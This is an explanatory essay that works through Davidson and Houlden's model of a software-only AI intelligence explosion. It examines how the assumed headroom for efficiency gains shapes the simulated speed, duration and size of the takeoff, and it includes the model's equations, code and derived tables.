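# How much do forecasts of a software-only AI takeoff depend on the assumed room for efficiency gains?

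## What do these models simulate, and where does the headroom number enter?

A software intelligence explosion is a period of rapid AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power (compute): learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model, and techniques that let a model work longer on an answer. Researchers have built small mathematical models to study how far such an episode would go, because nobody can test this in advance.

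Davidson and Houlden (2025) built one such model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and placed their forecast between two camps. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, found it plausible that AI would pass from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an explosion might last anywhere from seconds to years. Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubted that self-reinforcing software progress could continue for more than one order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten). Davidson and Houlden expect several OOMs. They think an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and they give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

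Their model extends a paper from the same research group, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That paper argued from empirical evidence that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns, but it left open how large the resulting explosion would be. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* takes a different approach to the same scenario, setting out a series of capability milestones. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need if they worked on software alone and how much AI would speed up the work. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* lets users estimate how much automation would speed up software progress if compute kept growing and no explosion took place.

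Any simulation of software improving on a fixed stock of chips has to address where the improvement stops. There is some effective limit, since no programmer will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator. The distance from the starting point to that limit is the headroom, usually measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the level of software at which a model allows no further improvement is its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put the headroom at 6 to 16 OOMs, a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold gain in efficiency, and say that a fair amount of guesswork went into the figure.

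### The scenario

The simulation begins when an AI developer deploys ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can do all of the company's AI research. Systems of very different strengths would fit that definition, so Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which raises research labour 900-fold. They chose this level as a compromise. If ASARA were much weaker, raising research labour tenfold for example, the explosion would start slowly and spread over years, and the growth in compute that they leave out would matter a great deal. If it were much stronger, much of the explosion would already have happened. The choice also affects the headroom, because the 6 to 16 OOMs are counted from ASARA onwards and a stronger starting system would already have used some of them.

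From that day on, compute stays constant. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers, or of faster or more capable ones, and their research improves the software further. Davidson and Houlden also assume there are no human bottlenecks, so the company never pauses to understand what its systems have found, check that its systems are safe, or assess legal risk. They call the fixed-compute assumption conservative because a real company would very likely keep buying chips.

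Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities by as much as it has in recent years. If that relation broke down, it would be hard to predict capability gains from the headroom figure, because ten OOMs of efficiency could bring large gains or rather small ones. For a sense of scale, they assume effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, and note that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

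### The law of motion for software

Davidson and Houlden borrow a standard growth equation from economics, of the type that economists call semi-endogenous. In their notation:

```
dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)
R     = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)
L     = d · S
```

S is the level of AI software and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour L with compute for experiments C. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed, so the model's behaviour depends on the three exponents. λ (lambda) captures the waste when many researchers work in parallel and duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call "stepping on toes". α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to experiments in producing research. β (beta) captures how improvements tend to get harder to find as software gets better.

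The last equation completes the feedback loop by making the supply of labour proportional to the quality of the software, because AI does all the research. The middle equation is Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. This means more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, although each addition helps less than the one before. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, a fixed stock of chips would hold progress back more and more as labour grew.

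Put the second and third equations into the first, divide by S, and the growth rate of software comes out as

```
growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)
```

so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β), and multiplies the time that the next doubling takes by 2^(β − λα). Labour pulls one way through λα. The growing difficulty of finding improvements pulls the other way through β.

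Little direct evidence exists on the separate exponents, and Davidson and Houlden therefore rewrite the formula with two quantities that are easier to relate to data:

```
p = λα
r = λα / β
time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
```

The parallel-labour exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%. The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this measure of effort, 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100 people.

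After full automation, each doubling of software also doubles research labour. If doubling the research effort yields more than one further doubling of software (r > 1), each doubling takes less time than the last. If it yields less than one (r < 1), each takes longer. The value of p doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, only how sharply the pace changes.

### Why the model needs a ceiling

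Left to itself, the equation gives an absurd answer whenever r is above 1. Write T for the time that the first doubling takes and q for the factor 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The successive doublings then take T, qT, q²T and so on. With r above 1, q is below 1, and the series adds up to

```
total time = T / (1 − q)
```

which is a finite number, although the series contains infinitely many doublings. Software becomes infinite on a date that anyone can calculate. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (p = 0.3, r = 1.2, and a first doubling of about 11 days) q is roughly 0.966, the sum is about 29 times T, and software reaches infinity some eleven months after the deployment of ASARA. A lower p would only postpone the date. At exactly r = 1 the equation gives steady exponential growth, and below 1 it gives growth that slows down for ever without quite stopping.

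When r is above 1, the equation predicts improvement without limit, which no real technology achieves. It describes the returns to research around the present level of software and does not include a limit on how good an algorithm can be. A modeller who wants a finite answer must add a limit from outside the equation, and the size of the answer will depend partly on that limit.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the headroom number determines how many doublings of software it takes for r to fall to zero, the point at which more research no longer improves software. They set a ceiling for software, count the doublings between ASARA and that ceiling, and subtract the same amount from r at each doubling so that r reaches zero just as software reaches the ceiling. Because the subtraction starts with the first doubling, the headroom number affects a run long before software is near the limit.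 Davidson and Houlden say that this way of lowering r is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative; r might equally stay high until late or fall sharply early on.

### Four lines of code

Davidson posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, and in the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* he answered a complaint about excessive detail by calling the model "Literally four lines of code". With shorter names for the variables, the four lines are these:

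```
S ← 2 × S
t ← t + T
T ← T × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
r ← r − r₀/N
```

The computer repeats these lines in a loop. Each pass is one doubling of software, which is all the first line records. The second line adds the time that doubling took to the clock t. Simulations more often advance by a fixed amount of time, such as a day or a month.

The third line uses the formula from the growth equation to set T, the length of the next doubling. While r is above 1, the exponent is negative and T shrinks. Once r drops below 1, the exponent is positive and T grows. As r approaches zero, 1/r becomes so large that the next doubling takes longer than any period of interest. Progress slows almost to a stop as software nears the ceiling, so the program doesn't need a separate instruction to stop it.

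In the fourth line, r₀ is the value of r when the company deploys ASARA, and N is the number of software doublings from that point to the ceiling. The assumed headroom determines N. The smaller N is, the more r falls with each doubling.

A user must supply p, r₀, N and the length of the first doubling to start the loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months, and they divide this time by the initial speed-up to get the length of the first doubling. The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates when ASARA is first deployed, before any further feedback. The output is a path of software over time, which the user can search for the 12-month or 4-month period with the most progress.

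### The inputs, and how the simulation treats them

Davidson and Houlden are uncertain about all four inputs and give a range for each.

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns parameter, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Headroom (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

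They then do a Monte Carlo run. The computer draws a value for each input at random from its range, simulates the explosion with those values, notes the result, and starts again with fresh draws. After many repetitions, the share of simulations in which some outcome occurred serves as its probability. A uniform distribution makes equal intervals equally likely, so a headroom between 6 and 7 OOMs comes up as often as one between 15 and 16. A log-uniform distribution does the same for equal ratios: an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. (In their summary Davidson and Houlden describe all the inputs as log-uniform, but the detailed account makes headroom the exception, and the median of 11 bears this out. A log-uniform range from 6 to 16 would have its median just below 10.)

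The simulated probabilities depend on the input ranges, and a Monte Carlo run cannot correct a range that was set too narrowly. A sensitivity analysis helps show this dependence. The analyst changes one input or its range, keeps everything else fixed, and checks how far the results move. Davidson did a small one in the LessWrong discussion when he raised one of the upper bounds behind the headroom range by 6 orders of magnitude and reran the simulation. Anyone can do the same, because the model is short and available online as an interactive tool.

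The range for the initial speed-up draws on four estimates, which run from 10 to 28. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much ASARA would speed up AI progress as a whole, and the geometric mean of their answers was 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. The same researchers gave higher figures when they estimated each source of speed-up separately, which imply a factor of 28. The AI 2027 team's estimate, based on how much researchers thought a loss of compute would slow them down, is 21. The model's own equation gives 15: having thirty times as many researchers speeds progress up by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making each of them think thirty times faster multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8, below all four, because they expect weaker AI systems to have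 found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of r on data from Epoch AI, a research institute, which estimated that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. They raise this to 2.8 because a more efficiently trained model can also be a more capable one, and then to about 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up the easy discoveries that have come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen between now and ASARA, and they calculate the size of this reduction by assuming that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits. The median value of r therefore depends on a guess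 about headroom even before the simulation begins.

The evidence for p is thinner. Davidson and Houlden set λ to 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence about it. They set α to 0.5, multiply the two to get a p of 0.3, and allow a factor of two in either direction. They draw p and r independently, so a high p with r unchanged implies a high β. Oddly, this means that research that parallelises well must also run into difficulty sooner. They defend the procedure by saying that their best evidence is about r and that the other exponents should adjust to fit it.

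### Where 6 to 16 OOMs comes from

The headroom range is the sum of two estimates, with human learning as the point where they join. Davidson and Houlden reckon that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, which over thirty years of learning comes to about 10^24. They suppose, as what they call a toy calculation, that the developer trains ASARA with 10^28 operations. ASARA's training would then be 4 OOMs less efficient than a human's, and they widen this to 2 to 6 OOMs because both figures are so uncertain. Human learning is not the best possible either, so they list ways in which an artificial learner might beat it, with a range for each:

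| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the task | 3 to 10 |
| Data of better quality | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| All the best human variations combined in one mind | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
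| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low ends multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some of the gains overlap, so they lowered the high end to 10. Adding the ranges of 2 to 6 OOMs and 4 to 10 OOMs gives 6 to 16 OOMs.

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The largest rests on a comparison with language models, whose developers have found that training works best with about 20 pieces of text data for every adjustable parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, at one data point a second, takes in only about 10^9 data points in thirty years. If the same rule applied to brains, which it may not, ours would be badly short of data. The entry for a better learning algorithm has much less support. One commenter on LessWrong asked why its upper end was 30 and not 300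 or 3 million, given that the known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess at such gains, that this entry was especially ungrounded, and that the true uncertainty about headroom was far greater than the range in his Monte Carlo run. The paper does not answer the commenter's question, and its cut from 14 to 10 is also a judgement.

The OOMs measure how much more capability a developer could get from a fixed amount of training compute, expressed as the equivalent increase in compute. They do not measure how far a developer could reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room for that reduction, since nobody could train a human-level AI with only the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three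 years and found no clear case of a much larger gain. These findings concern reductions in compute at a fixed capability, so they give less reason to doubt a figure of 16 OOMs than they first seem to. Lukas Finnveden made this point in the LessWrong discussion, and Davidson agreed that it weakened the argument against a high upper bound.

### OOMs, years and doublings

The headroom range is in OOMs, the published results are in years of progress, and the code counts doublings of software. Converting between them takes some care because the paper's explanation is easy to misread.

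The level of software, S, measures research labour. It doubles when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden judge that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of S, because a developer can use it to train a more capable model, and more capable AI researchers are worth more to the company than additional copies of the old ones. They derive the recent doubling time of S from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8 or 9 months. They shorten this to 6 months to include improvements made after training, then halve it to 3 to convert it to a doubling time for S.

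A year of progress means the progress AI made in a recent calendar year from compute and software together. Software doubled four times that year and supplied half of the progress. With compute fixed, software has to supply the other half as well, so a full year of progress takes eight software doublings. Davidson and Houlden likewise explain that three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress in that year.

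A footnote, however, converts the headroom into doublings at a rate of 4 per year. If these were software doublings, the published results would be impossible. The largest headroom in the range, 16 years, would allow 64 doublings, or 8 years of progress, so no simulation could produce ten years of progress. Yet 18% of them produce at least that much within a single year.

The most likely explanation is that the footnote literally means doublings of effective compute. Training efficiency that doubles every 6 months contributes two doublings a year, and growing compute contributes two more, for a total of four. When software has to deliver all four alone, each corresponds to two doublings of S, for a total of 8.

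A run of the online tool indirectly supports this. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Finnveden set r to 3.6, high enough that low returns would hardly ever limit progress, and got ten years of progress within one year about 60% of the time. Exactly 60% of the headroom range lies above 10, so headroom and results must be in the same unit. Only a rate of 8 software doublings a year fits everything that Davidson and Houlden report, though the code could conceivably count both at 4. The published probability of three years of progress in one is 57%. With r steady at 1, that much progress requires an initial speed-up above 6 at 8 doublings a year, which is also the threshold Finnveden uses, and 60% of the draws exceed it. At 4 doublings a year, a speed-up of 3 would be enough, and 85% of the draws exceed that. This check is rough because r varies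 between and within simulations, and it relies on the model's outputs rather than on the line of code that does the conversion.

From here on, then, one OOM of headroom equals one year of progress and 8 software doublings:

| Headroom (OOMs) | Years of progress | Doublings of effective compute | Software doublings, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 11 | 11 | 44 | 88 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 128 |

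The figures are slightly loose, because four doublings are a factor of 16, whereas an OOM is a factor of 10, or 3.3 doublings. Finnveden uses the stricter rate when he counts three years of progress as ten doublings of effective compute. The difference between OOMs of headroom and powers of ten in S is more important. At the median headroom of 11 OOMs, the ceiling for S is 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26. Someone who saw that number in the code could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Davidson and Houlden expect 26 OOMs of efficiency gains.

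In the median simulation, the first doubling takes 3 months divided by 8, or a little over 11 days. The third line of the code multiplies this by 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11 days, and the fourth line lowers r from 1.2 to 1.186. After about fifteen doublings, r falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. By then, software has gained a little less than 2 of the 11 OOMs available.

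## How does headroom change the speed, the duration and the final size of a simulated takeoff?

In Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, software progress speeds up slightly for about fifteen doublings and then slows down. Three charts in their paper show how this changes when one input varies and the others are held fixed. The headroom chart has curves for 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress, which in the model equal the same numbers of orders of magnitude (OOMs). The other two charts show values of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 for the returns parameter, r, and 2, 8 and 32 for the initial speed-up.

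With more headroom, software accelerates for longer and levels off at a higher level. With a higher r, it accelerates more sharply and for longer, but it also nears the ceiling sooner, so r falls sooner. Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time each doubling takes, so software follows the same path in half the time.

Comparing the three charts by eye is misleading because their curves cover unequal shares of the input ranges. The speed-up chart covers its full range, while the chart for r leaves out almost a fifth of the probability at each end. The headroom chart leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest fifth, and its middle curve uses a headroom value slightly below the median of 11.

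| Input | Values in the chart | Percentiles of the input range | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom (OOMs) | 7, 10.5, 14 | 10th, 45th, 80th | 3.6, 4.4, 4.9 |
| Returns parameter, r | 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 | 18th, 50th, 82nd | 1.5, 4.4, 10.3 |
| Initial speed-up | 2, 8, 32 | 0th, 50th, 100th | 1.1, 4.4, 6.7 |

Davidson and Houlden publish curves for these runs but not the totals in the last column. Those totals, like the other figures for single runs below, come from working through their four lines of code with the remaining inputs at their medians. The first year is the twelve months after the company deploys ASARA. It is also the fastest twelve months in every run except the one with a speed-up of 2, which has 1.3 years of progress in its fastest year.

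It is fairer to compare all three inputs over the same percentile range. From the 18th to the 82nd percentile, headroom rises from 7.8 to 14.2 OOMs, and first-year progress rises from 3.8 years to just under 5. Over the same range, first-year progress goes from 2.0 to 6.1 years when the initial speed-up varies, and from 1.5 to 10.3 years when r varies. Headroom still affects the first year least, but this depends heavily on keeping the other inputs at their medians, as the results at higher values of r show.

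### Speed

The pace rises while r is above 1 and peaks when r falls to 1. Since r falls in a straight line from its starting value r₀ to zero at the ceiling, it reaches 1 after a share 1 − 1/r₀ of the headroom has been used. Software therefore accelerates for the first 17% of the way to the ceiling if r₀ is 1.2, for 58% if r₀ is 2.4, and for 72% if r₀ is 3.6, the top of the range. These shares are the same for any headroom, but with a more distant ceiling, each share contains more doublings, and each of those doublings raises the pace a little further.

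How much further can be worked out exactly enough. The third line of the code says that each doubling of software doubles the pace p(1 − 1/r) times. Adding up these small changes over the doublings so far, and treating them as a smooth curve, gives

```
r after a share x of the headroom  =  r₀ · (1 − x)
log₂(pace / initial pace)          =  pN · [x + ln(1 − x)/r₀]
log₂(peak pace / initial pace)     =  pN · [1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀]
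```

where N is again the headroom in software doublings. The last line follows from the second by putting in the share at which the pace peaks, x = 1 − 1/r₀. It holds for r₀ above 1. Below that, the pace is at its highest on the first day, and no amount of headroom can raise the peak.

The next table gives the peak pace as a multiple of the pace just after deployment, with p at 0.3. Like the formula, these values are calculated from the model, not taken from a published result. The loop's peaks are a few per cent higher than these because it takes discrete steps.

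| Starting r | 6 OOMs (N = 48) | 11 OOMs (N = 88) | 16 OOMs (N = 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.4 | 9 | 55 | 340 |
| 3.6 | 39 | 820 | 17,000 |

At the median r, headroom has little effect on speed. Going from the bottom of the headroom range to the top raises the peak pace of software progress from 1.2 to 1.5 times the initial pace. With an initial speed-up of 8, the peak rises from 9 to 12 times the pace of recent years, or from about 4.6 to 5.9 years of overall AI progress per year. Software progress accelerates over only a sixth of the headroom, and the acceleration is weak.

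At an r₀ of 2.4, the same change in headroom raises the peak almost fortyfold. The formula multiplies the term in square brackets by headroom and uses the result as an exponent. At an r₀ of 1.2 that term is only about 0.015, so multiplying it by 48 or by 128 makes little difference. At 2.4 it is about 0.22, and the same change in headroom has a much larger effect.

The parallel-labour exponent p deserves more attention here than it usually gets, because it enters the formula only as a product with N. Doubling p therefore raises the peak as much as doubling the headroom. At 11 OOMs and an r₀ of 2.4, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6, the bottom and top of its range, raises the peak from about 7 times the initial pace to about 3,000 times. Davidson and Houlden describe p as the less important parameter, which is fair for whether progress accelerates but not for how high the pace peaks.

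A 340-fold peak seems implausible, because software would then double in less than an hour, compared with eleven days at the start, leaving no time to train a new model or finish most experiments. Davidson and Houlden examine the retraining part of this problem in a variant of the model. They assume that every time the pace of progress doubles, the duration of training must halve, which uses up some of the company's software gains. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six, because one of them goes into shortening training. In the code, this means replacing the exponent e = p(1/r − 1) with e/(1 + |e|).

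This correction reduces the table's peaks of 340 and 55 to about 170 and about 34, and barely changes the row for an r₀ of 1.2. Even after this mild correction, software at the 170-fold peak doubles about every hour and a half, and the variant sets no minimum length for a training run or an experiment. The large numbers in the lower rows are best read as a sign that the equation is being used outside the conditions it was built for.

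Davidson and Houlden nonetheless found that the variant barely changed their main results, because a very high peak rate of progress doesn't last. In a run with an r₀ of 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, the first three years of progress take a little over three months, and the next six years of progress take less than three weeks. At the peak, AI advances at a rate of more than 200 years of progress per year, but only 11 years of progress are available in total. Cutting the peak by a third lengthens this burst by days and takes almost no progress off the year's total.

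### Duration

If r stayed constant and above 1, extra headroom would add almost no time to the takeoff. Each doubling would be shorter than the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time. At the median p and speed-up, that time is about 11 months for an r of 1.2 and 3.3 months for an r of 2.4. Software would reach the ceiling within that time, however high the ceiling was.

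With r at 1.2, software would reach a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away after 8.9 months, one 11 OOMs away after 10.5 months, and one 16 OOMs away after 10.9 months. The last five OOMs, a 100,000-fold improvement, would take twelve days. With r at 2.4, software would reach a 16-OOM ceiling about seven hours later than a 6-OOM ceiling. At these values of r, headroom determines how big the explosion is but has almost no effect on how long it lasts.

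With an r of 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so the first year has only about 13 doublings, which amount to 1.6 years of progress. The second year adds four more. The lowest ceiling in the range is 48 doublings away, so the run does not come close to it. If r falls during the run, as it does in the code, the first year has slightly fewer doublings, about 11 with the lowest headroom and 12 with the highest. When r is low, the choice of ceiling therefore hardly matters on any timescale a forecaster would care about.

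In the actual simulation r falls, and duration is harder to define because the explosion fades without a clear end. One measure is how long software keeps accelerating. At the median r₀ of 1.2, this phase lasts about 2.8 months with 6 OOMs of headroom, 4.6 months with 11 and 6.3 months with 16. At an r₀ of 2.4, it lasts about 3.5 months in all three cases, because the extra doublings allowed by more headroom are so short that they add little time, much as they would with a constant r.

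Headroom also changes how long software progress stays above its recent pace of one doubling every three months, which human researchers achieved with growing compute. At the median r₀, this period lasts about 21 months with 7 OOMs of headroom, 29 months with 11 and 34 months with 14. At an r₀ of 2.4 it lasts only seven to ten months, even though software improves far more, because high returns use up the headroom quickly. The longest explosions in this model occur when returns are high enough to keep up the pace for a while but too low to bring software near its limits.

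What happens near those limits is strange. Recall that r enters the exponent as 1/r. Halfway to the ceiling r has half its starting value, and with a tenth of the distance left it has a tenth. In the median run, when ten doublings remain, each takes nearly four times as long as the one before. When two remain, the last takes more than 1,600 times as long as the one before it. The effect on the calendar is drastic:

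| Progress made in the median run (of 11 years available) | Time since the deployment of ASARA |
|---|---|
| 4.4 years | 12 months |
| 5 years | 15 months |
| 6 years | 26 months |
| 7 years | 6 years |
| 8 years | 41 years |

The final doubling before the ceiling would take around 3 × 10^17 years, many times the age of the universe. Even with an r₀ of 2.4, it would take about 12,000 years. In the smooth version of the model, unlike the loop with discrete steps, software never reaches the ceiling for any combination of inputs in Davidson and Houlden's ranges.

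The later rows assume fixed compute, which would stop being realistic long before six or forty years had passed because a company would buy more chips, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. They do show how much the results depend on the assumption that r falls steadily. With an r₀ of 1.2 and 11 OOMs of headroom, software reaches the ceiling in ten and a half months if r stays constant until then, and never reaches it if r falls in a straight line. There is no good evidence for either path, so we can't tell from a headroom of 11 OOMs alone whether a takeoff would deliver all 11 or half as many.

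### Size

Headroom sets a nominal limit on total software progress, but forecasters usually want to know how much progress happens in a period short enough to matter, such as a year. That amount can be far below the limit, and how far depends mostly on r. The first-year totals below, again calculated from the four lines, use the three headrooms and the three values of r from Davidson and Houlden's charts. The share of the headroom is in brackets.

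| Headroom | r₀ = 0.6 | r₀ = 1.2 | r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 OOMs | 1.4 years (21%) | 3.6 years (52%) | 6.8 years (96%) |
| 10.5 OOMs | 1.5 years (14%) | 4.4 years (41%) | 9.9 years (94%) |
| 14 OOMs | 1.5 years (11%) | 4.9 years (35%) | 13.0 years (93%) |

Doubling the headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs adds less than a tenth of a year of progress at the lowest r, 1.3 years at the median and more than six years at the highest. The published headroom chart keeps r fixed, so it can't show this difference. The ceiling seems secondary if we look only at runs with the median r, but it seems to determine the result almost entirely in runs with an r₀ of 2.4, because software uses up more than nine-tenths of the headroom within the year.

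In the middle column, the ceiling affects progress in the first year even though software stays well short of it, because r falls from the first doubling onwards. After 24 doublings, or three years of progress, r has fallen to 0.69 with 7 OOMs of headroom, but only to 0.94 with 14. By then the 7-OOM ceiling has slowed research considerably, although more than half of the headroom is still unused. At the median, headroom in this model matters less as a final limit on software than because having less of it slows progress more from the start.

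Progress approaches the ceiling only slowly. Ten years after deployment, median runs with 7, 11 and 14 OOMs of headroom have made 5.4, 7.3 and 8.6 OOMs of progress. The curves appear to flatten out at roughly these levels, so a reader who mistook the flat part for the ceiling would underestimate the ceiling, by several OOMs in the last two cases. Raising the headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs adds only about three OOMs of progress over the ten years.

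The nominal ceiling is a hard limit on the total progress a run can make. Davidson and Houlden rely on this limit for the upper end of their forecast. They write that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times faster than in recent years and could potentially be more than 10 times faster, but it won't be 30 times faster without a major change of paradigm. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 OOMs of efficiency gains after ASARA, almost twice the top of their range. They think such a year is more likely to come from a paradigm change, which would bring large advances without large increases in effective compute.

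The claim about 30 times therefore depends on headroom. The equation can produce that pace. With an r₀ of 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, progress is many times faster than that for a few weeks, and with a constant r above 1 and no ceiling, the year's total could be infinite. If the headroom were 35 OOMs, nothing else in the model would rule out thirty years of progress in one. The claims about 3 and 10 times depend less on headroom, because even the lowest headroom in the range leaves room for three years of progress, and a little under two-thirds of the range leaves room for ten.

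### What a given size would mean in capability

Years of progress and OOMs give little idea of what the resulting AI could do. Davidson and Houlden consider six years of progress, which at the recent rate is a million-fold increase in effective compute. In their example, the company begins with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It ends with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would exceed the best human expert in ability by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

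The conversion comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research. A company can use better algorithms to run more copies of an AI, run each copy faster or make each copy smarter, and Greenblatt proposes one way to split the gain. He supposes that for each OOM of effective compute, the company gets 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. For an AI that is already the best, another tenfold improvement means being as good as the best engineer on ten Earths.

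Six OOMs therefore multiply the number of copies by 3^6, or about 700, and the speed by 1.25^6, or a little under 4. They also improve rank by a factor of 20^6, or nearly 8 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between median and best is 3 OOMs of rank. Eight OOMs are about 2.7 times that gap, which they round up to three.

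Under the same rule, the 3.6 OOMs of progress in the first year of the median run with 7 OOMs of headroom would give the company about 55 times as many copies. Each would think a bit more than twice as fast and be ahead of its starting level by about one and a half steps from median to best. With 14 OOMs of headroom, the first year would bring about 220 times as many copies, each three times as fast and about two steps ahead. Either outcome would be extraordinary, but neither run reaches the million-fold gain in the first year. The median run with 11 OOMs takes 26 months to reach it.

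Davidson and Houlden note that the illustration starts at a somewhat higher level than the simulation, because ASARA's copies match the average employee, not the best in the world. Redwood Research's post also equates a year of progress with a 15-fold gain in effective compute, while Davidson and Houlden use a tenfold gain. A million-fold gain is therefore about five years of progress by the post's measure and six by Davidson and Houlden's.

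The larger doubt concerns the quality of the systems. In the simulation, six years of progress is 48 doublings of software, modelled as about 3 × 10^14 times as much research labour. More copies and higher speed account for a factor of only about 3,000. The remaining factor, around a hundred billion, represents each system being smarter, converted into an equivalent number of extra copies. Nobody has observed a difference in quality between researchers that is this large, and the number comes entirely from extending a rule of thumb beyond the range where people have some data.

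Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work, and says that his split between copies, speed and quality is only one possibility. He also prefers a measure of quality other than ranks, because he thinks ranks understate how quickly AI improves once it has passed the best humans. In the board game Go, for example, he thinks the best program anyone could now train with 10^25 operations would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, even though it might be only 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute above the point where programs began to beat the human champion.

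He therefore also states the gain in standard deviations of ability within a profession, and guesses that each OOM adds 1.2. Six OOMs would add about 7 standard deviations and leave the AI around 6 above the top of the human range. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, which is a smaller gap than the one between the AI and that person.

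The evidence for 1.2 is slight. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on a set of exams where the spread of human scores is known. The gain ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Successive versions of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models show a similar step on programming and mathematics contests. But he gets 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. Depending on the estimate, the same six OOMs could correspond to anywhere from 6 to 36 standard deviations.

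Equal steps in ability also may not be equally useful. Greenblatt points out that the best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than the median, which suggests that returns to ability are still high at the top of the human range, but he thinks it plausible that they drop off steeply just beyond it. Davidson and Houlden's assumption that effective compute will keep improving capabilities at the historical rate is similarly uncertain. They call it arguably aggressive, since a company may have to spend a lot of its compute generating good training data, which earlier systems got from human writing. It could also be too cautious if researchers find architectures that make better use of each doubling of effective compute.

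## What happens to the forecast when the headroom range is widened?

With headroom between 6 and 16 OOMs and the other inputs at their published ranges, Davidson and Houlden get these results:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The paper recommends taking at most one significant figure seriously. Its appendix gives the same baseline as 56% and 17% for one year, so a one-point difference is probably due to random sampling. Among the runs that make ten years of progress within a year, two-thirds do so within four months.

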